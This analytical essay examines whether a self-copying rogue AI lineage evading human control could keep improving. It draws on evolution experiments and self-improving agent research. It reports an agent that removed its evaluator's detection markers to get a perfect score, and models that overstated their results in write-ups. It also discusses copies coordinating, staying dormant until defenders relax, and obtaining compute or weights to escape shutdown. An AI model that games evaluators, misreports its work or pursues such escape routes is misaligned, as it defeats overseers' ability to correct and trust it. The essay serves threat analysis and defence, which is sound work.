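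Defenders would change the environment on purpose. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect controls favour the versions best able to escape them, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this would make a feral AI hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. He points out that computer viruses and antivirus software have been in such a race for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He acknowledges that early humans wiped out several species of large animals, but he thinks rogue AI systems would be in a weaker position than those humans because they would face well-behaved AI systems of similar ability.

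The history of computer viruses is only partly reassuring about self-copying AI. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but people design them, and they can't study a new defence and plan a way around it. Defenders now have AI systems too. Whether the balance holds depends on which side improves faster, and we can't tell that from the history of ordinary viruses.

A lineage is less likely to stop changing if its opponent keeps adapting, but it may not keep improving. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, bacteria and phages kept evolving after resistance and infectivity had levelled off. A rogue AI lineage might likewise keep changing to avoid the latest defences without getting better at avoiding older ones. If avoiding each new defence meant giving up something else, such as copying speed, the lineage's overall fitness could level off while it kept evolving.

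Defenders might also end the process, as bacteria sometimes did when their phages died out. A lineage that doubles every four days without interference would shrink if defenders removed more than about 16% of its copies each day. A slow-growing lineage would therefore be vulnerable to steady removal, unless its copies were hard to find.

Unlike bacteria exposed to an antibiotic in a flask, AI agents might plan a joint response to efforts to remove them. In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao model AI systems whose copies act independently, but they caution that real copies may coordinate. For example, copies might stay inactive until defenders relaxed. Lo and Zhao also say it is hard to estimate how accurately people could target harmful systems. That accuracy would largely determine how many copies defenders removed.

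### Copies kept running and tasks completed

The fitness of a rogue AI lineage is its success in keeping copies running. Its capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. An agent needs some capability to obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, but fitness and capability can each rise without the other. For example, an agent that became better at mathematics might not keep any more copies running.

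Fitness could also rise while capability fell. Suppose each copy of a capable agent makes an average of 1.2 new copies before it stops running, while a smaller, less capable version makes 1.5 because it needs less computing power. If the two start in equal numbers, the smaller version will make up about 90% of the lineage after ten generations. Similarly, in Standish's Tierra run, a program that appeared late was only about half as complex as the first. LTEE hypermutators also became fitter on glucose while losing some of their ability to grow on other foods.

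Selection for copies might therefore lead to a plateau or even a decline in capability, especially if simple agents can survive on fewer resources than capable ones. Such a lineage could still do harm. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. But if defenders became good at removing simple agents, selection would favour more capable ones, much as parasites in Avida selected for hosts that could perform harder functions.

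The number of copies is not a reliable measure of fitness either. In an LTEE flask, glucose limits the number of cells, yet fitter types have kept replacing less fit ones for more than 80,000 generations. A rogue AI lineage that had filled every computer it could reach might stay at 10,000 copies for months while better versions replaced older ones. Defenders who only counted copies could mistake the steady count for a plateau in fitness. To tell whether the lineage was still improving, they would have to compare old and new versions under the same conditions, as LTEE researchers do with frozen samples.

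## Directed variation in theory and in AI search experiments

An AI agent that changes itself on purpose might have three advantages over a lineage that relies on random mutation. More of its changes might be useful, it might combine several changes that would each do harm alone, and its copies might inherit what it learned from earlier attempts.

These advantages would affect a lineage's progress in different ways. Producing useful changes more often is like having a larger supply of beneficial mutations. In Wiser and colleagues' model of the LTEE, a larger supply speeds up adaptation but leaves the shape of the fitness curve unchanged, so gains keep shrinking. Making several changes at once could raise a plateau by reaching versions that no series of single improvements leads to. Inherited learning could change the curve's shape, but only if it made each generation better at finding the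 next improvement.

### Selection, learning and search in one model

Lo and Zhao used a mathematical model to compare natural selection alone with inherited learning and with search that agents direct themselves. Every individual chooses action A or action B, and in each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody. Only individuals that chose it have offspring. If A succeeds in 60% of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose A. A lineage whose members all chose A would die out the first time B succeeded.

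If A succeeds with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the lineage chooses it, the average growth lost per generation, measured in logarithms, is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

In Lo and Zhao's example, A's success rate has risen from 40% to 60%. A lineage that has not adjusted loses 0.081 in log growth rate per generation, so it typically grows about 8% less each generation than it could. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now ideal.

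Under selection alone, the population adapts only as descendants of these rare individuals take over. With inherited learning, everyone else also closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on. With directed search, they first try one or more variants, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning continues from there. The table gives the average number of generations needed.

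| Share of the loss removed | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With search, 1 variant | With search, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Under selection alone, a rare type takes most of the 145 generations to become common. If it were ten times rarer at the start, it would take about 28 generations longer. The model also leaves out mutation, so comparing 145 with 6.2 generations does not measure how much better directed changes are than random ones.

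The model also assumes that the ideal behaviour stays fixed after the initial change and that every variant moves towards it. These assumptions limit what the model can show about plateaus, because the population approaches the same maximum growth rate under all three mechanisms. Learning and search get it there sooner but can't raise the maximum.

Extra variants also bring diminishing returns. If a single variant could close the whole gap, trying *n* variants would speed up adaptation in proportion to

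1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

This sum is about 2.9 for 10 variants, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in variants adds roughly the same amount. On harder problems, where no variant can close the whole gap, the benefit is limited. In Lo and Zhao's example, even an unlimited number of variants would make long-run adaptation less than twice as fast as one variant does. If each variant carries a penalty, an agent that wants to keep its total penalty low should try fewer variants on harder problems.

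### How often directed changes help

In real searches, many proposed changes are useless. The clearest evidence comes from systems in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The system puts high-scoring programs back into the model's prompt, so later proposals can build on them.

FunSearch, an early system of this kind, produced a new result on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) report in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The paper's results required on the order of a million samples from the language model.

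Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger models and can edit whole programs instead of single functions. *AlphaEvolve*, the 2025 paper on the system, reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method known for the previous 56 years needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Some of the matched results may already have been the best possible.

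The AlphaEvolve team also tested a version that always gave the model the original program instead of its own best results. This version did worse, which shows that building on earlier successes helped. The comparison does not show how directed changes compare with random ones, because a language model wrote the changes in both versions.

A similar comparison comes from Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs to compete against 294 written by people. A program that the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of them. When the model made eight attempts, 22.1% of the human programs lost to at least one of the results. When the researchers ran a separate evolutionary search against each human program, with 1,000 rounds of changes,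 the resulting programs together beat 89.1%.

The model's knowledge was therefore far less useful without selection. Larger models did not significantly improve the results in preliminary tests. Kumar and colleagues note that the same method could use random mutations, and they cite work in which a language model's knowledge made searches faster by orders of magnitude, but their own comparisons do not measure that advantage.

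AI agents can also improve their own scaffolds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps a new version only if it scores higher. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that people had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

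An acceptance rate of 7% is not obviously better than the success rate of random mutation in bacteria. In Couce and colleagues' experiments, 0.9% to 6.8% of insertions helped the LTEE's ancestors, depending on the method. But bacterial genes tolerate random changes much better than ordinary computer code does, so directed changes to an agent's scaffold probably have a large advantage over random ones, even if most directed changes fail.

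### Combining changes

Directed search can make large changes in a single step. One of AIDE²'s accepted agents, for example, had a redesigned method for choosing what to try next and a new way of managing memory. Random changes to single instructions would be very unlikely to produce either.

Large changes also seem more likely to help. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 searches with four systems that resemble AlphaEvolve. An AI judge sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types. The most common type adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's overall design had about 1.5 times the odds of improving the score, and edits that brought in outside software had about 3.6 times the odds. The second figure is less reliable because it rests on only 104 edits, and the judge and a human checker often disagreed about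 which edits were of that type.

Even so, the searches reached their best designs step by step. AlphaEvolve's matrix method took 15 successive changes. In the Core War experiment, the search kept a varied collection of programs, including poor ones that might lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues kept only a single best program instead, performance fell, especially in later rounds. The language model evidently still needed intermediate steps, much as one of the Avida populations reached EQU through a harmful mutation.

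AIDE² has no such way to preserve promising but inferior versions of its agent. Each rewrite starts from the best agent so far, so a harmful change survives only if the same rewrite includes enough helpful ones to raise the grade. Because one rewrite can combine several changes, AIDE² can get past harmful steps more easily than bacteria can, but it could not follow a route that required several rewrites with a lower grade in between.

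### What later attempts learn from earlier ones

Current systems are not very good at learning from their failures. In Pelleriti and colleagues' searches, about 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had already deleted. The median gap between deleting a line and adding it back was only five iterations. The share of added lines that had been deleted before rose as the search went on in 118 of the 121 searches.

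Some repetition is harmless, since a line that did not help in one program may help in another. But the rising share suggests that the models spent more and more of their effort on old material. A rogue AI lineage could have the same problem even if it kept complete records, because later agents would still need to find and use the relevant parts.

AIDE² found a partial remedy. Its original agent put the full search history into most prompts, so the prompts kept growing. The final agent used short summaries instead and, when errors were frequent, a few recurring error messages. This made prompts about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks, so the agent could take more steps for the same money. Passing on less information can thus improve inheritance. This also means that a lineage could improve how it learns, which has no close parallel in the LTEE.

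### Whether the searches slow down

Most of Pelleriti and colleagues' searches made a few large gains and then stopped improving. Each ran for 100 iterations, but the best program was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks. On the programming tasks, the typical search found its best program about halfway through.

Many late gains on the mathematical tasks also required little invention. The researchers took programs from the middle of a search and used a standard optimisation method to adjust their numerical settings, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best score from the whole search. The later iterations had mostly refined existing designs, which the standard method could do far more efficiently.

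The AlphaEvolve team describes a similar sequence in its mathematical work. Early programs were good at making large gains from a simple starting point, while later ones specialised in fine-tuning solutions already close to optimal. Directed variation can therefore use up large improvements first, as random mutation does.

AIDE² kept improving for longer but showed signs of slowing. It accepted two of its first six rewrites, five of the next 79 and none of the last 14. With only seven successes, this pattern could be due to chance. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the human-developed one. But it outperformed the agent from step 47 on only two of them, so the last two accepted rewrites did not bring a general improvement.

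Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the improved agent was also better at making improvements. They had the step-47 agent do the rewriting and compared it with the human-developed agent that had originally done it. Each ran three times for 50 steps. Their average final grades were nearly identical (0.780 and 0.782). The self-improved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but the researchers considered three runs too few to show a real difference. More runs would have been too expensive.

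In Core War, an evolving set of opponents kept improvement going. Kumar and colleagues ran 96 searches in which each new program had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. On average, later winners could beat or tie with more human-written programs they had never faced than earlier winners did. But their behaviour changed less and less from round to round, partly because of the design, since one new opponent matters less when there are already many old ones.

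The researchers also looked for sets of three programs in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles let a lineage keep replacing its winners without making lasting progress. Training against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one reduced the number of cycles by 77%. An AI lineage that remembered old opponents might likewise keep its defences against them, which the bacteria and phages in fluctuating selection could not do.

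None of these searches lasted long enough to establish a plateau. Fitness in the LTEE seemed to have nearly levelled off after 10,000 generations but then kept rising, and an AI search that seems to level off within 100 steps might also keep improving. The results do show that returns can diminish even when changes are made on purpose.

### Improving the wrong thing

Directed search depends on an evaluator, and a faster search can make a poor evaluator more harmful. Lo and Zhao gave their agents a target that differed from the true ideal. The agents approached this wrong target as quickly as they would have the right one, and trying more variants only made them reach it sooner.

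Suppose the true ideal in their example is still 60%, but the evaluator scores 55% highest. The agents would remove about 94% of the original loss and then stop improving, although their scores would keep rising towards the maximum. Natural selection would still favour individuals with the ideal behaviour, but their advantage would be so small that, starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 1,800 generations to become half of the population.

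This kind of mistake occurs in real searches. For the programming tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on private tests that the searches had not used. Two of the four systems had raised their public scores while lowering their private ones on at least 30% of the problems examined. On one problem, the private rating of one system's program rose by 1,606 points, while that of another system's program fell by 1,610 even though its public score had improved. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, another system of self-modifying agents, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluator used to detect invented tool use.

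Better evaluation can reduce the problem. AIDE² chose between agents based on test data that the agents could not see. On separate tasks, the original agent's apparent gains did not carry over to real use in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final agent.

For a rogue AI lineage, the true test would be whether its copies kept running. Agents that relied on quicker tests, such as success at simulated tasks, could pass on changes that did not help them survive. Selection would eventually remove the worst of these changes, but only as fast as copies multiply and disappear, which is slower than agents can edit themselves.

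### Research that becomes harder

Human research is also a form of directed variation, and it shows diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen across many industries. The density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady rate, but by the time of the study, maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

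Economists often describe research with an equation of the same form as the one behind the LTEE's power law:

growth rate of technology = *c* × research effort / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the current level of technology, *c* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. If research effort stays constant, technology follows a power law and its percentage gains keep shrinking. Chip density avoided this slowdown because companies kept adding researchers.

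Better AI can do more research, so advances in AI could themselves increase research effort. If effective effort rises in proportion to *A*^*h*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*h* − *β*). Progress still slows if *h* is less than *β*, continues at a steady percentage rate if the two are equal, and accelerates if *h* is greater.

In the power law fitted to the LTEE, the exponent that corresponds to *β* is about 10.5, so each 1% rise in fitness slows adaptation by about 10%. Under the same rule, an AI lineage would need each 1% gain to make its search about 11% more productive to keep improving at the same pace. Progress in AI may become harder much more gradually than that. But under the equation, progress can slow even if each improved agent is somewhat better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues' test could not establish that improved agents were even somewhat better at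 making improvements.

### Faster progress at AI companies

Recent evidence from AI companies points towards acceleration. METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

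METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If so, without that help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

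Progress has also sped up in how well OpenAI's base models predict unseen text. According to OpenAI records that METR analyzed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

These findings count against the idea that directed improvement must slow steadily from the start, but they do not show that acceleration will last. A new method can make large gains possible, as the ability to use citrate did for one LTEE population, and progress may slow again once developers have made those gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an earlier speed-up that coincided with several changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for running models. One of the study's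 four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because recent training had not focused on the kind of task it tests.

The gains also depended on very large amounts of computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but the company still needed compute to train models and test ideas. AI can also help make better use of compute. For example, AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. A rogue AI lineage could copy such ideas but could not repeat the training without similar hardware.

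These measurements also don't show what AI can achieve without human researchers. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully match it. The write-ups by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results.

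## Fixed model weights as a possible ceiling

AI companies' recent gains depend on training new models. A rogue AI lineage might be unable to do that, because training takes far more computing power than running a finished model. Every copy would then inherit the same weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts of an agent that can change: the model, its context (prompts and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. If the model is fixed, selection could act only on the other three, which make up the scaffold, and on how long each copy runs.

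A lineage with fixed model weights might hit a ceiling because a scaffold mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. A better editing tool prevents clumsy mistakes, and good notes save an agent from repeating work. Once an agent has the best tools and notes for its model, its remaining failures come from the weights. The lineage would then make its largest gains early and level off, like a population with a limited stock of beneficial mutations.

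An agent with fixed weights can still write programs that do what its model can't, just as a person who is bad at arithmetic can program a calculator. It could even write a program that trains a new model. Fixed weights therefore don't set a strict logical limit on what an agent can do, and how much they limit it in practice is an empirical question.

### An agent that rewrote its own scaffold

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an agent could improve by rewriting its scaffold while its model stayed frozen. The first agent had a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. Its model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in 2024.

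The system kept an archive of every agent that could still edit code. In each of 80 iterations, it picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. OpenAI's o1 model analysed the parent's failures and suggested one improvement. The parent wrote the change into its own code, and the system tested the new version on programming tasks.

On SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The Polyglot scores came from only 50 tasks, so the best agent was probably partly lucky. On the full Polyglot benchmark it scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The evolved agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the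 best one.

Zhang and colleagues ran three restricted versions of the system to find out which features mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive holds only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad change made every later improvement harder, and the system gained almost nothing. When the first agent wrote all the changes, scores rose early but soon levelled off. This suggests the evolved agents had become better at improving agents, something Srikanth and colleagues could not establish for AIDE². Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not due to chance. But on SWE-bench, the full system cost about $22,000,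 more than twice as much as the last two versions in the table.

The full system kept finding better agents during the run, but not steadily. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the versions from iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents. Eighty iterations are too few to show whether a plateau was near, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have gained more.

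OpenHands, a scaffold built by people, scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, close to the score of Zhang and colleagues' system. The two scaffolds were developed separately, so their similar scores may mean that the model's own limits were holding both back, though it could also be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues think that the underlying model limits their system, and they suggest letting future versions retrain it.

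### New scaffolds compared with new models

Zhang and colleagues also tested other models in the first and the evolved scaffolds, without evolving the scaffolds further. The results allow a direct comparison between improving the scaffold and replacing the weights.

| Benchmark and model | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
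| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini, used in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with either Claude model in the first scaffold helped more than the whole evolutionary run did. The evolved scaffold added only about one point for the Claude models, so most of its changes had probably compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini. Similarly, mutations in yeast that lacked a gene often helped less once researchers restored the gene. The Polyglot run also had outside help, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the changes to o3-mini's scaffold.

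On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the first scaffold but scored 9.5 points higher in the evolved one. The benefit of a new model therefore depends on the scaffold around it, which is a kind of epistasis. A lineage could gain a great deal without changing its weights if its scaffold was crude, but much less if the scaffold already suited its model.

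Developers have known for years that changes around a model can substantially improve its performance. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the methods they surveyed, such as better prompts and access to tools, improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Since then, developers have trained models to do much of what those methods added, including reasoning step by step and using tools.

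Models with new weights have also scored well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50%. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 80.9% of SWE-bench tasks and the open model MiniMax M2.5 had solved 80.2%, according to Brain Drip. Their scaffolds had improved too, so the new weights don't explain the whole rise.

### Extra running time

A lineage could get more out of fixed weights by letting each agent work longer. How much this helps depends on whether the agent can check its work, as a simple calculation shows.

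A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. It would then complete a task twice as long as its horizon in a quarter of its attempts, and a task ten times as long in one of every 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An agent that could recognise success would need about 1,000 attempts on average to complete the longer task. For a task a hundred times as long as the horizon, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts, too many to be feasible.

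If the agent can divide the task into parts and check each part before going on, a task ten times as long as its horizon becomes ten parts. Each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 20 short attempts. A task a hundred times as long as the horizon takes about 200. The agent can do this with the same weights, as long as it has a memory to keep the finished parts.

The largest successes of this kind have come in fields where checking is easy. In Core War, where a match shows at once which program is better, Kumar and colleagues' long searches far outperformed single attempts. The OpenAI agents that Lo and Zhao describe could check their proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem by computer.

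An agent surviving outside human control would have fewer such checks. It might learn that a plan was bad only when defenders shut it down, and then it could not try again. Extra running time also uses computing power that could keep other copies running. Zhang and colleagues' better agents generally cost more to run than the first one, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

### Falling behind the frontier

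Even if a lineage kept improving its scaffold, it could fall behind newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that multiplies them by

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If the trend continues, a model that stays the same will have about a tenth of the frontier's time horizon after one year and a hundredth after two. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a lineage that kept using one unchanged would face models with a horizon of about 270 hours in a year.

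A scaffold that doubled the frozen model's horizon would make up for only 3.6 months of this. In the calculation above, repeating whole tasks could make up for the first year, with about 1,000 attempts per task, but not the second. To keep pace through its scaffold alone, the lineage would have to double its horizon again every 3.6 months, and none of the scaffold experiments has shown gains that continue in this way.

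The pace of progress at the AI frontier may change. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. If progress slowed, a rogue lineage with fixed weights would fall behind the frontier more slowly.

A lineage can lose ground in this way without becoming any less capable. In an LTEE flask, types that kept improving would eventually displace one that had stopped, even if it grew as well as before. A rogue lineage would compete mainly with defenders and other AI systems, which may not all use the newest models.

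### Changing the weights cheaply

A lineage might be able to change its weights by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a limited set of examples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this typically takes under 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, 1% is 10²³ operations. 100 chips, each running at an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could do that in about 29 days.

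Further training can also bring broad gains. Developers usually train a model to predict text first, in pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that how well a model predicts text after pretraining does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. GPT-4o and o1 were also about equal at predicting text, but scored 127 and 142.5.

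Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a more recent example. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it has the same base as its predecessor but received substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, up from 44 for the earlier model and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

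These examples weaken the fixed-weights argument, because a developer can produce something like a new generation of model without repeating pretraining. But the companies had a lot of computing power and many tasks with reliable scoring. A small lineage might fine-tune a model for a few useful skills long before it could reproduce gains as broad as Moonshot's.

### Training on its own output

A lineage would also need training data. Its own output is the easiest to get, but models trained only on earlier models' output tend to get worse.

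Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's outputs shows a rare skill, and an agent trains the next model from scratch on 1,000 of the first model's outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the skill, in which case the next model can't learn it. Its own outputs won't show the skill either, so the loss is permanent. Chance eliminates rare abilities much as it eliminates the least-mutated members of a small population in Muller's ratchet.

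Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before it, and the models lost rare patterns and predicted real text less accurately. Keeping some of the original human-written data reduced the damage. A lineage that saved such data could limit the damage in the same way.

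Selecting which outputs to train on can improve a model as well as prevent decline. If an agent trains the next model only on programs that pass a test or proofs that a computer has checked, the results of those checks give that model information the previous one lacked. Reinforcement learning works on the same principle. But the method depends on the quality of the check, and a lineage would have no quick and reliable way to check whether a change helped its copies survive.

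### Training a new model from the beginning

Full retraining would remove the ceiling altogether, at a much higher cost. If a lineage controlled 1,000 chips and each did an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take

10²⁵ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

This assumes that the chips run without interruption and exchange data quickly. Chips scattered across many places would usually be much slower. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, those of frontier models would grow about sixfold before the run finished.

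Frontier models take more computing power than this, though less than many people had thought. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. A commenter there replies that the figure does not cover every model, so the largest may have used more. On the same 1,000 chips, 10²⁶ operations would take about eight years.

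The cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling, partly because of better data, and this helps anyone who trains a model later. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions may differ for large models. If they are similar, a lineage with stolen chips but poor data would get much less from its training than a company would.

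Retraining would also slow reproduction, because chips that train a new model can't run copies of the old one. Agents that retrained would multiply more slowly than others for months, and selection might remove them before the new model gave them an advantage, just as it usually removes cells with a harmful mutation that could later lead to something better. Other agents could also wait and copy the finished weights. A lineage whose agents cooperated could avoid these problems, but selection among competing copies would work against cooperation.

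### Adopting a newer open model

A lineage could instead download better weights that someone else trained. This would cost far less than retraining and could bring a full generation of progress at once.

Open models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their benchmark scores on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, matched the score that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, the lag was 177 days. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

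Those figures may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. At the current pace of doubling, a lineage 93 days behind the frontier would have a bit over half of its time horizon, and one ten months behind would have about 15%. Either way, the gap would stay roughly constant, whereas a lineage that never changed its weights would fall further behind every month.

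A lineage that improved in this way would have no plateau of its own, but its progress would depend on human developers. If they stopped releasing strong open models, its weights would be fixed again. Developers can also choose which abilities to release. Maier describes how Moonshot, before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws).

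The best open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at two bytes each take up 5.6 terabytes, about 300 times as much as a model with 9 billion weights. A lineage confined to ordinary consumer devices would have to wait for smaller models to become as capable.

Switching models could also undo part of what the lineage had gained. On Polyglot, a scaffold that had evolved around one model barely improved the performance of two others. Even if it inherited the lineage's memory and tools, the new model might not share the old one's aims and could refuse to continue the lineage's activities.

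### Surviving without improving

A lineage with fixed weights might survive even if it never caught up with frontier models. It only has to replace copies as fast as it loses them, and a model that can do this today will still be able to do it next year wherever defences have stayed the same. Frontier progress affects its survival only to the extent that defenders use it, and some computers will have outdated protection for a long time. In the LTEE, cells that could not use citrate similarly survived for a long time alongside cells that could.

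A rogue AI lineage's fitness could rise while its capability stayed fixed, because copies that used less computing power or attracted less attention would leave more descendants.

But fixed weights would make the lineage an easier target. If it used an open model, defenders could run the same weights to test countermeasures in advance. Changes to its scaffold would make its behaviour less predictable, but weaknesses in the model would remain in every copy. The lineage could change only part of itself in response, so defenders would be in a similar position to the phages in Paterson and colleagues' experiment that met the same strain of bacteria at every transfer.

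The ceiling also depends on when the lineage begins. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a lineage that starts with the best available weights in December 2027 will have a far higher ceiling than one that starts today. Whether it could survive would then depend on how much defences had improved over the same period.
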